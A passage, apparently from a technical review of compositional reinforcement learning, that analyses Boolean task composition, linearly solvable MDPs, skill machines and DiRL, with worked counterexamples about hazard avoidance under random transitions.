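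Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof raised the slip probability as high as 0.5 and used up to 16 goals. Both composition methods stayed close to the optimum at low slip probabilities and fell below it at high ones. The original method fell further, especially on expressions with many negations. With 16 goals and a slip probability of 0.5, its average return was 0.85 lower than the goal-set method's when about half the terms were negated, and 1.34 lower when 60% to 80% were. These differences are large given that a wanted goal is worth 2.

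However, slips in these rooms are a mild kind of randomness because they affect only movements, and the episode ends only when the agent chooses to stay at a goal. A slip can delay the agent but can't end the run in the wrong place. The agent also reselects the best goal at every step, so it can switch if a slip takes it closer to another wanted goal. By contrast, a single slip can end the task on a floor with breakable decorations.

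### A counterexample with uncertain outcomes

Suppose an agent must choose once between actions a and b. Action a leads to goal g1 or goal g2 with probability 0.5 each. Action b leads to g1 with probability 0.6 and to a hazard with probability 0.4. For the task "g1 or g2", action a always succeeds and b succeeds 60% of the time.

Suppose a wanted goal gives a reward of 1, an unwanted goal gives 0, and steps have no penalty. The hazard ends the episode, so it counts as an unwanted goal. Let N be the size of the wrong-goal penalty. Action a is worth 0.5 − 0.5N when the agent heads for g1, because ending at g2 now incurs the penalty. It is worth the same when the agent heads for g2. Action b is worth 0.6 − 0.4N when the agent heads for g1, and less for any other goal. At its best, b is therefore worth 0.1 + 0.1N more than a, so it is the better action for any penalty size.

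Raising the penalty only increases b's lead, because the penalty treats the other acceptable goal exactly like the hazard. It also creates a worse problem. Add an action c that leads straight to the hazard. The world value function includes the hazard as a possible goal, and an agent heading for it with action c arrives for certain and pays no penalty, so c is worth 0. The combined values for "g1 or g2" are:

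| Wrong-goal penalty N | a | b | c | chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | b |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | b |
| 10 | −4.5 | −3.4 | 0 | c |
| true success probability | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | a |

Once N exceeds 1.5, the agent chooses to go to the hazard. The definition requires a large penalty because the required size grows with the expected time to reach a goal, which is infinite here because no action is certain to reach g1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest setting the penalty to the lowest number the computer can store.

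Taking the maximum over wanted goals only would rule out c, but the agent would still prefer b to a. The designer could also depart from the definition by penalizing the hazard more than a wrong goal. With N = 1, a hazard penalty above 1.5 makes the agent choose a. But if b reached g1 with probability 0.99 and the hazard with probability 0.01, the hazard penalty would have to exceed 99. The right penalty again depends on probabilities that the designer may not know.

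Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give a more general counterexample. It has one action for every non-empty set of goals, and each action leads to a random member of its set. The penalty for an action is 0.5 divided by the square of the set's size, so larger sets have smaller penalties. If the task rewards reaching either g1 or g2, the action for exactly that pair is worth 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. The action for g1 alone is worth 0.5, and the action for the pair plus a third, unrewarded goal is worth about 0.61. The best action is always the one whose set matches the task's goals, so ten goals require 1,023 different best actions. They conclude that no method can always find the best action by taking a maximum or weighted average over a small number of stored value functions. This is a worst case, and many real environments will have far fewer useful actions, but it rules out a general fix for the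 max rule.

### Adding desirabilities instead of taking the maximum

The max rule fails because it credits an action for only one goal at a time. Adding values could credit the action for both goals, and this is exactly right in linearly solvable MDPs, a class of stochastic problems. Todorov (2009) sets out the theory in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*.

In these problems, the agent doesn't choose from a list of actions. The environment has passive dynamics p(x′ | x), the transition probabilities when the agent does nothing, and the agent can replace them with other probabilities u(x′ | x). It pays a state cost q(x) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between u and p, which measures how much it has changed the dynamics. It can't use a transition that has probability zero under p. If v(x) is the lowest expected total cost from state x, the desirability of x is z(x) = exp(−v(x)).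 Todorov shows that

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′ | x) z(x′),

where the sum runs over next states x′, and that the best u(x′ | x) is proportional to p(x′ | x) z(x′). At a terminal state, z is exp(−final cost).

The equation is linear in z, so a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. In a second paper, *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, Todorov considers several tasks that share passive dynamics, state costs and terminal states but have different final costs. If the desirability of every terminal state in a new task is a weighted sum of its desirabilities in the old tasks, the same weighted sum gives the exact desirability of every other state.

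Suppose the passive dynamics lead from x to g1 with probability 0.3, to g2 with probability 0.3 and to the hazard with probability 0.4, and q is zero. The task "g1" gives g1 desirability 1 and the other two 0, so z₁(x) = 0.3. Similarly, z₂(x) = 0.3 for "g2". Their sum is 0.6, and the resulting policy hedges between the goals in a way the max rule could not find. It goes to each goal with probability 0.5 and never to the hazard. Its cost-to-go from x is −log 0.6, or 0.51, compared with 1.20 for heading to g1 alone.

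With zero state cost, z is the probability that the passive dynamics would end in a wanted goal. The probabilities of separate outcomes add, so adding two tasks' z values gives an exact Boolean "or", but only when the tasks have no goals in common. If they share a goal, the sum counts it twice and the agent will favour it.

### Does the hazard stay forbidden?

If the hazard h has infinite final cost in every component task, then z_k(h) = 0 for each k, so the weighted sum at h is also zero, whatever the weights. Since u(h | x) is proportional to p(h | x) z(h), the combined policy, like each component policy, enters h with probability zero.

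If one component lacks the barrier, the combined policy lacks it too. Suppose the designer trained the "g2" task with a final cost of 2.3 at the hazard instead of an infinite one, so that z₂(h) = 0.1. With equal weights of 1, the combined policy's unnormalised probabilities are 0.3 for g1, 0.3 for g2 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for the hazard. After normalising, the agent enters the hazard about 6% of the time. A smaller positive weight on the faulty component reduces this probability but can't make it zero. The barrier in the "g1" task doesn't prevent this, because adding zero to a positive number leaves it positive.

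This agrees with the logic, because "g1 without the hazard, or g2" permits a route to g2 that risks the hazard. For the avoidance clause to cover the whole task, a designer has to put it in every part of an "or".

Even with every barrier in place, the zero probability depends on the agent's unusual freedom to change the dynamics. In *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (2012), Dvijotham and Todorov give the key restriction that noise and controls must act in the same subspace, meaning the agent must be able to push in any direction the noise does. The slippery cell in the office violates this restriction because every attempt to leave it has a 2% chance of landing on the decoration, whatever the robot does. If we treated those probabilities as passive dynamics, the model would let the agent remove the 2% chance at a control cost of about 0.02. The real robot cannot do this and breaks the decoration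 in about 2.2% of crossings.

Todorov also describes a way to approximate an ordinary MDP with a linearly solvable one. On a machine-repair problem, the resulting policy was 0.9% worse than the optimum, but Todorov had no theoretical bound on the error. A policy with a small average loss could still move onto a hazard that is avoidable in the approximate model.

### Entropy-regularised learning

Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning looks similar. The agent chooses ordinary actions but is penalised for deviating from a default policy, and a larger value of the parameter β makes the penalty smaller. Adding the tasks' exp(βQ) values gives a soft version of "or". *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, by van Niekerk and colleagues, proves that composition can be optimal in this setting, assuming deterministic transitions.

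In the Bellman equation, the agent's choice of action appears inside a logarithm of an average of exponentials, which becomes linear when we exponentiate both sides (without discounting). Random transitions break this linearity because the environment's randomness appears as an ordinary average outside the logarithm, and the exponential of an average is not the average of the exponentials. In Todorov's problems, the agent controls the random transition itself, so this outer average disappears.

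The earlier counterexample also applies to the soft "or". Let β be 1, a wanted goal be worth 0, and every other ending be worth −10. Action a is then worth −5 in each single-goal task, and action b is worth −4 for g1 and −10 for g2. The soft "or" assigns log(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁵), or about −4.3, to action a and about −4.0 to action b. The agent chooses b again, although the true values for "g1 or g2" are 0 for a and −4 for b.

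### Why "and" is harder

Todorov's framework combines tasks by adding their desirabilities, but it has no similar operation for "and". Suppose the passive dynamics lead to g1, g2 or g3 with probability one third each. Task A is to reach g1 or g2, and task B is to reach g2 or g3. Both have desirability 2/3 at the start, while "A and B" has 1/3. If both tasks had the same two goals, each would still have desirability 2/3, but "A and B" would have 2/3 as well. The desirabilities of A and B therefore don't determine that of "A and B", because they don't contain enough information about which goals overlap. World value functions avoid this problem by keeping the goals separate.

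Researchers working with entropy-regularised learning have used averages instead. According to *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023), Haarnoja and colleagues (2018) showed that a weighted average of the component tasks' value functions bounds the optimal value of a task with the averaged reward, and that acting on this average works well in practice.

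Averaging rewards only approximates "and", because an agent still gets partial reward for meeting one condition. If "blue" and "square" each give a reward of 1, a blue square has an average reward of 1, but a blue circle still has 0.5. If each step carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent will go to the blue circle whenever the circle is more than five steps closer than the blue square. Averaging also weakens avoidance. If only one of two skills was trained with a penalty of 10 for breaking a decoration, the penalty in the combined task is 5.

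Averaging value functions can also overestimate the value of the averaged task. Suppose a corridor leads to a fork, with a reward of 1 for task A on the left and a reward of 1 for task B on the right. Each skill gives the corridor a value of 1, so the average is 1. But the agent can take only one branch, and either branch has an average reward of 0.5. Hunt and colleagues (2019) showed that an agent can learn the difference between the two values as a correction. This solves the averaged task exactly, but that task still differs from "and" because it rewards the agent for completing only one of the two tasks.

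### Bounds when the parts are exact

Adamczyk and colleagues ask what the parts can still tell us about the combined task when transitions are random and rewards are arbitrary. They use ordinary value functions and combine rewards by taking the maximum for "or", the minimum for "and" and the negative for "not". Their bounds hold for both standard and entropy-regularised learning:

- The optimal value of "A or B" is at least max(Q_A, Q_B).
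- The optimal value of "A and B" is at most min(Q_A, Q_B).
- The optimal value of "not A" is at least −Q_A.

The bound for "or" is useful for safety because, in standard learning, an agent that acts on the maximum also achieves at least that value. It can always follow the best single skill from its current state, and it switches only when another skill has at least as high a value. In the counterexample, if success gives a reward of 1 and we ignore the one step of discounting, the maximum is 0.6, for action b. The agent misses the perfect option but succeeds 60% of the time, which is no worse than its best skill.

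"And" has no such lower bound. For example, if task A is to reach g1 or g2 and task B is to reach g2 or g3, only g2 satisfies both. Action d leads to g1 or g3 with probability 0.5 each, and action e leads to g2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise to a hazard. The minimum of the two tasks' values is 0.5 for d and 0.4 for e, so the agent chooses d and never reaches g2.

The bound for "not" is valid but can be almost uninformative, because we can't tell from a skill for reaching something how well a robot can avoid it. Suppose the robot can hit a decoration with probability 0.9 if it tries, and can also avoid it completely. From the skill for hitting it, we learn only that the robot can keep the probability of a hit to 0.9 or less.

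Adamczyk and colleagues also bound the values in the other direction, using a correction C. For "or", the optimal value is at most max(Q_A, Q_B) + C, where C is the optimal value of another task whose reward measures how badly the max rule fits one step of the dynamics. In the counterexample, C is 0.5 for action a and 0 for b. The value of a is therefore between 0.5 and 1, and the value of b is exactly 0.6, so the bounds correctly show that b may not be the best choice.

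But finding C means solving another reinforcement learning problem, so the result is no longer zero-shot. The largest one-step misfit divided by 1 − γ is a bound that is easier to compute, but at γ = 0.99 it is about 50 in this example, where no value can exceed 1. In the maze experiments, the combined values were closer to the optimum when transitions were nearly deterministic.

### When the parts contain errors

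Learned value functions are only approximate. Adamczyk and colleagues extend their bounds to skills whose values are all within ε of the truth, provided the rule for combining them is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the inputs changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. For max and min the multiple is 1, so errors of up to ε in the skills' values change the combined value by at most ε. If the values of the two skills in the counterexample are accurate to within 0.05, the lower bound on the optimal value drops from 0.6 to 0.55.

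In the Boolean task algebra, "not" combines three learned functions, each with error up to ε, so its error can reach 3ε. The error doesn't grow further with longer expressions if the agent always uses the same Q_upper and Q_lower, because a second "not" cancels the errors these two functions introduced in the first, and max and min never produce an error outside the range of their inputs' errors. The goal-set method copies its values from Q_upper or Q_lower, so its error stays within ε. This fits Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's results on heavily negated expressions, and they also suspect that negation amplifies estimation errors.

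Such errors matter more when the values of competing actions are closer. Without slips, every value in the four rooms is a multiple of 0.1, so a wrong action is at least 0.1 worse than the best one. The agent therefore acts optimally as long as every combined value is off by less than 0.05. With the original rules and a "not", the learned functions must be accurate to about 0.017 to guarantee this.

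Without such a gap between actions, the agent can lose a little at every step. If the combined values are within δ of the optimal ones, the standard bound on the policy's total loss is 2δ/(1 − γ). For δ = 0.03 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 6, which guarantees nothing when success is worth 1. *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition*, a follow-up by the same team as the Boolean task algebra, also bounds the performance of a transferred policy. For each new task, its agent decides whether its existing skills are good enough or whether to train a new one, starting from the combined policy.

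## Skill machines: choosing a combined skill at each stage of the task

The Boolean rules select the goals at which a run may end, but a skill machine can also put goals in order and forbid things on the way. It has the same states as a reward machine and assigns each state a Boolean combination of pretrained skills, so the agent can start on a new formula without further training.

### Why a sequence of skills is not enough

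Suppose a robot moves on a plane with green buttons, a red cylinder and some blue regions, and has one skill for reaching each kind of object. In the example that Nangue Tasse and colleagues use, its new task is to go to a button and then to the cylinder without ever entering a blue region:

F(button ∧ X F cylinder) ∧ G ¬blue.

If the robot runs the button skill and then the cylinder skill, it visits the objects in the right order. But each skill was trained only to reach its object, so the robot drives through any blue region on its route. It may also stop at a button inside a blue region. Combining "button" with "not blue" would rule out that button, but the robot could still cross a blue region on its way to another button.

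Training a separate skill for every case is infeasible. Three propositions give 8 possible labels, so there are 2⁸ = 256 conditions the robot might have to reach and another 256 it might have to maintain on the way. With ten propositions, each of these numbers grows to 2¹⁰²⁴, a 309-digit number.

### Recording violations in the state

*Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (Nangue Tasse, 2024) describes the full construction, which changes the environment in two ways before training starts.

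One change is a terminating action, which lets the agent decide with every move whether to end the episode there. If it ends the episode, the propositions true at that place become part of the goal it has reached.

The other change extends the agent's state to a pair ⟨s, c⟩, where c is the set of constraints violated so far in the episode. For example, the constraint d̂ is violated once the proposition *decoration* changes from false to true, or back. After a step from a state with label l to one with label l′, the agent adds to c every constraint whose proposition is in exactly one of l and l′. Constraints stay in c until the episode ends. A robot that walks over a decoration and stops at the office reaches the goal {office, d̂}, while one that walks around the decoration reaches {office}.

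The terminating step adds nothing to c, so the robot can enter a blue region on its last step. This allows tasks such as "reach a cylinder in a blue region without crossing a blue region first".

A task primitive for a proposition or constraint p is this enlarged environment with a reward of 1 for ending at a goal that contains p and 0 otherwise. The matching skill primitive is the world value function for that task. All primitives share the same states, actions and transitions, so the rules for "and", "or" and "not" apply to them. The rules also apply to d̂, so a Boolean expression can restrict the whole route.

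Each constraint doubles the number of states. The office's 108 cells become 216 states with one constraint and would become 110,592 with ten. The agent therefore tracks only one constraint in the office and Safety Gym experiments.

The agent learns only Q_upper and Q_lower and copies each primitive's values from them, as in the goal-set method, so it doesn't have to train each primitive separately. In the published pseudo-code, the reward for Q_lower is always 0, so its correct value is 0 everywhere, and in effect the agent learns only how soon it can reach each goal it has seen. In a deterministic environment with discount factor γ, a goal k steps away is worth γᵏ⁻¹.

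Ending at the wrong goal also gives 0, instead of the Boolean task algebra's large penalty. A robot therefore has no reason to enter a hazard to escape the penalty. However, the max rule can still produce the wrong action when outcomes are uncertain.

### Planning over the reward machine

Formally, a skill machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, δᵤ, δ_Q⟩. The first three parts come from the reward machine, and δ_Q replaces the reward function. For each machine state u, it gives the values of a combined skill, maximised over goals. To find that skill, the agent:

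1. gives a reward of 1 to transitions into the accepting state and 0 to all others;
2. runs value iteration over the reward machine, as in reward shaping;
3. takes the expression on the highest-valued transition from u as the target, σ_P;
4. joins the expressions on all zero-value transitions from u with "or" and turns their propositions into constraints, which gives σ_C;
5. combines the skill primitives for σ_P ∧ ¬σ_C.

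Value iteration here uses only the reward machine, so it takes almost no time and needs no steps in the environment. For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, it gives:

| Machine state | Expression on the transition | Leads to | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0, no coffee | coffee ∧ ¬decoration | u1 | **0.9** |
| u0, no coffee | ¬coffee ∧ ¬decoration | u0 | 0.81 |
| u0, no coffee | decoration | broken | 0 |
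| u1, has coffee | office ∧ ¬decoration | delivered | **1** |
| u1, has coffee | ¬office ∧ ¬decoration | u1 | 0.9 |
| u1, has coffee | decoration | broken | 0 |

The combined skill is coffee ∧ ¬decoration ∧ ¬d̂ in u0 and office ∧ ¬decoration ∧ ¬d̂ in u1.

Suppose the robot starts next to the coffee machine. It steps onto it, the reward machine moves to u1, and c resets to the empty set for the new stage. There are now two routes to the office, one of 3 steps across a decoration and one of 7 steps around it:

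| Goal reached | Steps | "reach the office" alone | combined skill in u1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {office, d̂} | 3 | **0.81** | 0 |
| {office} | 7 | 0.53 | **0.53** |

A robot that runs only its office skill breaks the decoration, while the skill machine steers the robot around it. The machine stops at delivery, so the task here is again the weaker version.

### The optimal policy and the planned one

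*Skill Machines* proves that every reward machine has a skill machine that can reproduce the optimal policy (Theorem 3.3), meaning that in every state, the optimal action is among those with the highest value under the combined skill. The proof assigns each machine state the skill for the goal that the optimal policy reaches.

This choice works if the goal's label identifies the place. But in the earlier example, both coffee machines have the label {coffee}, so no Boolean expression can select one without the other. The skill for {coffee} leads to the near machine, but the optimal policy goes to the far one.

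The theorem still holds in this case, but it doesn't help the robot choose an action. A skill that accepts every possible goal gives all actions the same value, because the robot could stop anywhere and collect the reward. The optimal action therefore ties with every other action for the highest value. If each coffee machine had its own proposition, the robot could have a skill for the far one.

Theorem 3.4 is about the skill machine that the agent actually plans. It says that the resulting policy is satisficing, meaning that it reaches an accepting state, though perhaps not by the best route. Like hierarchical learning with reward machines, it is only optimal stage by stage. The theorem has four premises:

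- The environment is deterministic. If every route includes the slippery cell from the first example, even the best policy sometimes fails, so no theorem could promise acceptance.
- The skills are exact. With γ = 0.9 and a goal 40 steps away, a step towards the goal is worth about 0.016 and a step away from it about 0.013, so errors of 0.002 could make the robot turn around.
- The expressions on the transitions are in negation normal form, which means that "not" applies only to single propositions. This costs nothing, because any Boolean expression has such a form. For example, ¬(mail ∨ decoration) becomes ¬mail ∧ ¬decoration.
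- The agent can achieve every one of these expressions from every state of the environment.

The one-sentence proof combines the optimality of the skills and of value iteration with the fact that every transition is achievable from every state.

### Does "achievable" include avoiding the hazard?

The expression coffee ∧ ¬decoration describes a single moment, so a robot achieves it by standing at the coffee machine, even if it walked over a decoration to get there. But the skill the robot runs also requires ¬d̂, and the premise doesn't imply that this is achievable.

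For example, a corridor one cell wide might contain, in order, an office, the start, an empty cell, a decoration and a coffee machine. The robot can walk from any cell to any other, so it can achieve every expression on the reward machine from any cell. But the only route to the coffee crosses the decoration, so the robot can't reach the goal {coffee} without d̂, and every action has value 0.

The robot then gains nothing by staying off the decoration either. If it breaks ties at random, it will wander up and down the corridor and, with probability 1, eventually step on the decoration. It could have satisfied the avoidance clause forever by staying in the office. The combined skill therefore keeps the robot off the decoration only while a decoration-free route to the target exists.

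The same gap appears in tasks that can be completed. This matters because the theorem assumes a satisfiable reward machine, and no policy can complete the task in this corridor. Suppose instead that there are two coffee machines, and the far one has a clear route to the office. The near one is below a ledge that the robot can step down but not climb, and the only way out is over a decoration. Every expression is still achievable from everywhere. The robot goes to the near machine, and from there it can't deliver the coffee without breaking the decoration.

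So a goal should count as achievable only if the robot can reach it while avoiding whatever the stage forbids, from every state in which the stage can begin. Nangue Tasse and colleagues call their reachability assumptions mild, which seems fair on a floor where the robot can reverse every move, because a robot that reached the coffee machine without touching a decoration can go back the same way. It is less fair in places with ledges or doors that lock behind the robot.

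Even this stronger premise isn't quite enough, because a skill machine excludes only transitions with value 0. Take the task "fetch coffee, then reach the office without passing through the mail room", with a fresh attempt allowed after each failure:

F(coffee ∧ X(¬mail U office)).

If the robot enters the mail room with coffee, the reward machine goes back from u1 to u0. At γ = 0.9 this transition has a value of 0.81, so the combined skill doesn't exclude it. Suppose the shortest route from the coffee machine to the office leads through the mail room, and a longer one goes around it. The robot takes the short route, loses its progress there, returns for more coffee and repeats this forever. It never reaches acceptance, even though every expression is achievable from every state without entering any hazard.

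A stricter construction would exclude every transition to a different machine state that is no closer to acceptance. If the target were always achievable under that restriction, each stage would end closer to acceptance, and the run would have to finish because there are finitely many stages. However, this construction would add constraints to track, and fewer environments would satisfy its reachability assumption.

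### Tests with dead ends

Nangue Tasse tested two cases in which the original premise fails. In both, the robot could enter one of the office's coffee locations but never leave it.

The first task was the usual coffee delivery. When the robot started closer to the coffee in the dead end than to the other coffee location, it entered the dead end and failed. Hierarchical learning with reward machines reached the same final performance because it also heads for the nearest coffee.

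The second task was to reach the office, but not before reaching the coffee:

F office ∧ (¬office U coffee).

Here the planning step caused the skill machine to fail completely. If *coffee* and *office* were true at once, the task would be complete in one transition, so value iteration gives coffee ∧ office a value of 1. Fetching coffee first gets only 0.9. The agent therefore pursues coffee ∧ office, although no cell has both labels. The agent keeps a list of the goals it has reached during training, and the planner could use that list to discard such expressions, but the published algorithm doesn't do this.

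*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) presents a later method for following new formulas and reports a similar weakness. Its agent also pursues subgoals greedily and can miss a solution to a satisfiable formula. Without a model of the environment, there is generally no way to know beforehand whether a solution exists.

A designer also has to decide what the robot should do when it can't avoid a hazard. *Comp-LTL* (Bergeron, Serlin and Leahy, 2024) uses a different rule, "minimum-violation" semantics, under which the robot reaches its target and passes through as few other labelled regions as possible. In the corridor, this robot would walk over the decoration and fetch the coffee. That may be right for a cheap vase and wrong for a person lying on the floor, but at least the behaviour doesn't depend on how the robot breaks ties.

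### Experiments in the office

The main experiment used an office grid with ten propositions and one constraint, for decorations, which makes 11 skill primitives. The agent trained them once, for 100,000 steps, and then used them for four tasks:

- deliver coffee;
- patrol rooms A, B, C and D;
- deliver coffee and mail, in either order;
- deliver mail until none is left, then coffee while people are in the office, and then patrol rooms A, B, C, D and A.

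All four tasks forbid breaking decorations. There were four experiments, three on single tasks and one on all four tasks together. The baselines, including plain Q-learning, CRM and HRM, trained for 400,000 steps in each experiment. Nangue Tasse averaged the results over 60 runs.

The skill machine was close to optimal from the first evaluation. Plain Q-learning did poorly at delivering both coffee and mail and never learned the longest task. Only HRM and the skill machines did well on that task, which suggests that splitting a long task into stages matters more than sharing experience between stages, which is CRM's method.

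These scores are total rewards, so they don't separate broken decorations from slow or unfinished deliveries. The agents also took a random action 10% of the time during evaluation, so even an agent with a safe policy could step onto a decoration.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's independent re-run is more useful here because they measured how often the agent satisfied the whole formula. They evaluated each of the four tasks over 50 episodes at every checkpoint, in three training runs. The success rate converged to 1 on all four tasks, although returns on the patrol and the longest task sometimes collapsed during training. This is good evidence that the method works when its premises hold, but the experiments used a deterministic grid with tabular skills, so they can't show how the method behaves when those premises fail.

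### Experiments with learned networks

The Moving Targets domain is the video game from the previous section, in which the agent collects coloured shapes. The agent learned its skills with deep Q-learning, using five propositions (three colours and two shapes) and five constraints. Nangue Tasse compared the skill machine with optimal policies on four tasks, across 100 runs of at most 50 steps each. The skill machine's average returns were very close to optimal.

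The skills' errors sometimes compounded into failures on the two tasks with the hardest conditions. One was to keep collecting objects that are blue or square, but never blue squares. The other was to collect a blue object that isn't square, then a square that isn't blue, and repeat. The results are average returns, which don't measure how often the agent violated the avoidance clause by picking up a blue square.

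The plane with buttons and blue regions comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning research. The robot observes 60 continuous values and chooses a direction and a force. Its four skill primitives cover the three kinds of object and one constraint for blue regions. The original evidence is six pictures of trajectories, one per task. They show that the composed skills can solve the tasks in continuous spaces, but not how reliably.

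Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof measured success rates on the same six tasks, running 500 episodes per task at each checkpoint. Success rates rose with training, but there were only two training runs, which give little information about how much the failure rate varies from one trained set of skills to another.

Nangue Tasse also reports a few trials on a real wheeled robot in a four-room maze. A run failed if the robot hit a wall. Without position corrections, a policy from simulation succeeded in 3 of 5 runs on a short route and 0 of 3 on a longer one. A skill machine succeeded in all 7 runs over the two routes, but an overhead camera was used at the end of each stage to guide the robot back to its position in the simulation.

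The corrections took 74% of the running time on the short route and 86% on the longer one. They also made skills much easier to join, because each new skill started from almost the same place as in simulation. No run used a skill machine without corrections, so we can't tell how much the machine contributed. All seven runs succeeded, but with so few runs, the true success rate could be as low as 65% (at 95% confidence).

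### Repairing the policy by further learning

When the composed policy isn't good enough, the agent can continue training on the specific task with Q-learning. It learns new values Q_T(s, u, a) for the environment and reward machine together. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest value of

max{γ Q_T, (1 − γ) δ_Q},

and otherwise it acts at random. At first Q_T is close to zero, so the agent mostly follows the composed skill. As Q_T grows, the agent relies on it more. In both dead-end tests, the agent learned the optimal policy this way, even for the task on which the skill machine alone had failed completely.

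The agent should eventually drop the composed skill, because on long tasks the mixed rule can keep selecting it even when Q_T is correct. With γ = 0.9 and 30 steps left in the task, a correct Q_T is about 0.047, which the rule scales to 0.042. If the nearest coffee machine is 3 steps away, the composed skill's value is 0.81, which the rule scales to 0.081. Since 0.081 is larger, the robot would still go to that machine, even if it were a dead end.

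Skill machines don't need this kind of fine-tuning to guarantee satisfaction when the corrected premises hold, contrary to the objection by Bergeron and colleagues. If the premises fail, fine-tuning often helps, but it provides a different guarantee. Theorem 3.4 covers the first run on a new task, whereas Q-learning guarantees only that the values converge if the agent keeps exploring forever, and a robot that explores at random will break decorations while it learns.

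In a stochastic environment, discounting may still make the final policy prefer a risky shortcut. Nangue Tasse names deterministic dynamics and reachability as the two assumptions future work should relax.

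## Learning reach-avoid skills along a graph of subtasks

The theorem for skill machines assumes a deterministic environment and exact skills. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) requires neither. Its algorithm, DiRL, trains one skill per subtask, measures how often each skill succeeds, and searches for the sequence of subtasks most likely to satisfy the formula. DiRL must be trained again for each new formula, but it provides a lower bound on the satisfaction probability that holds even when transitions are random.

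### Writing a task in SPECTRL

DiRL takes its tasks in SPECTRL, a language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020) introduced in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. It has four constructs, where b is a condition on a single state:

- "achieve b" requires the run to reach a state where b is true.
- "φ ensuring b" requires the run to satisfy φ, with b true in every state along the way.
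- "φ₁; φ₂" requires the run to satisfy φ₁ and then φ₂.
- "φ₁ or φ₂" requires the run to satisfy at least one of the two.

The coffee task becomes

(achieve coffee; achieve office) ensuring ¬decoration.

The brackets matter. If "ensuring ¬decoration" applied only to "achieve office", the robot could break anything it liked on the way to the coffee.

An infinite run satisfies a SPECTRL formula if some finite prefix of it does. The avoidance clause therefore stops applying once delivery is complete, as in the co-safe version of the task. Žikelić and colleagues prove that SPECTRL can express every specification that can be decided from the first H steps of a run, for some fixed H. A requirement to patrol forever cannot be decided this way.

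### From the formula to a graph

DiRL turns the formula into an abstract graph. Each vertex is a region of the state space, and each edge is a reach-avoid task: start in one region and reach the next while respecting the edge's safety condition. The edges never form a loop. The construction follows the formula from the inside out:

- "achieve b" gives a start vertex, a vertex for the states where b is true, and an edge between them.
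- "ensuring b" keeps the same graph, adds b to every edge's safety condition, and removes the states where b is false from every region after the start.
- The semicolon joins the final vertices of the first graph to the vertices that directly follow the start of the second.
- "or" merges the two start vertices.

Suppose the office has a near and a far coffee machine, and the designer writes

((achieve near or achieve far); achieve office) ensuring ¬decoration.

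The graph has four vertices (the start, the two machines and the office) and four edges, one from the start to each machine and one from each machine to the office. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a run satisfies the formula exactly when it completes the edges of some path from the start to a final vertex. The graph has at most one more vertex than the formula has operators.

This equivalence is purely logical, so the graph contains no information about walls. It has an edge from the near machine to the office even if the robot can't get out of that corner. DiRL detects this by trying to train a skill for the edge.

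### Training a skill when the search needs it

DiRL chooses a path using a version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. An edge whose skill succeeds with probability p has length −log p. Adding these lengths along a path corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path has the highest product.

In an ordinary shortest-path problem, the costs are known in advance. Here, each cost depends on a skill that doesn't exist yet. DiRL therefore repeats the following steps:

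1. It picks the unprocessed vertex that is cheapest to reach, beginning with the start.
2. If this vertex is final, it returns the sequence of skills that leads there and stops.
3. Otherwise, it runs that sequence of skills many times and collects the states in which they enter the vertex's region.
4. For each edge out of the vertex, it trains a skill from those states, estimates the skill's success probability p, and records the cost −log p.

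Suppose the near coffee machine stands among decorations and training gives these results:

| Edge | Success probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| start to near machine | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| start to far machine | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| near machine to office | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| far machine to office | 0.98 | 0.02 |

DiRL trains the two skills that begin at the start vertex and processes the near machine first, because the path to it has the lower weight. The route to the office through the near machine has a total weight of 1.66, so DiRL processes the far machine next and finds a route with a total of only 0.13. The office is now the unprocessed vertex with the lowest weight, and the search ends with a path whose success probabilities have a product of 0.88. The route through the easier machine would have given 0.19.

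Training skills only as the search needs them saves work when there are many options. If a third machine were reachable with probability 0.5, a negative log probability of 0.69, the search would finish before processing that machine and would never train a skill from there to the office.

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best path when edge weights are fixed, but here the weight of an edge depends on how the robot reached the start of that edge. Suppose two corridors lead to the same coffee region. The first gets the robot there with probability 0.95 but leaves it in a corner, from which the best possible delivery skill succeeds half the time. The second gets it there with probability 0.90 but leaves it in the open, from which delivery succeeds 99% of the time. DiRL keeps the first corridor because it is more likely to get the robot to the coffee region, so the overall probability of success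 is 0.48 instead of 0.89. Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore call the search order a heuristic.

### Why the product is a lower bound

Let p₁ be the probability that the first skill completes its edge from the task's starting states. Let p₂ be the probability that the second skill completes its edge, given that the first has succeeded, and so on up to p_k. By the chain rule of probability, all k skills succeed in turn with probability p₁p₂⋯p_k. Since each cost is −log p, this product equals exp(−path cost), and so

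satisfaction probability ≥ p₁p₂⋯p_k = exp(−path cost).

Because the environment is Markov, what happens after a handoff depends only on the state at the handoff. DiRL can therefore measure these conditional probabilities by testing the second skill from stored states, without replaying the first.

This is an inequality because a run can satisfy the formula in ways that the product doesn't count. For example, a robot heading for the near coffee machine might pass the far one and then enter the office. It has then delivered coffee without completing the edge it was working on.

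A run can also complete the planned path later than the product allows for. Suppose the task is to fetch coffee and then reach the office without entering the mail room. The robot reaches the coffee machine, enters the mail room, returns to the coffee machine and then reaches the office without entering the mail room again. This run satisfies the formula if we count from the second visit to the coffee machine. In the product, the run is a failure because the second skill is measured from the first visit.

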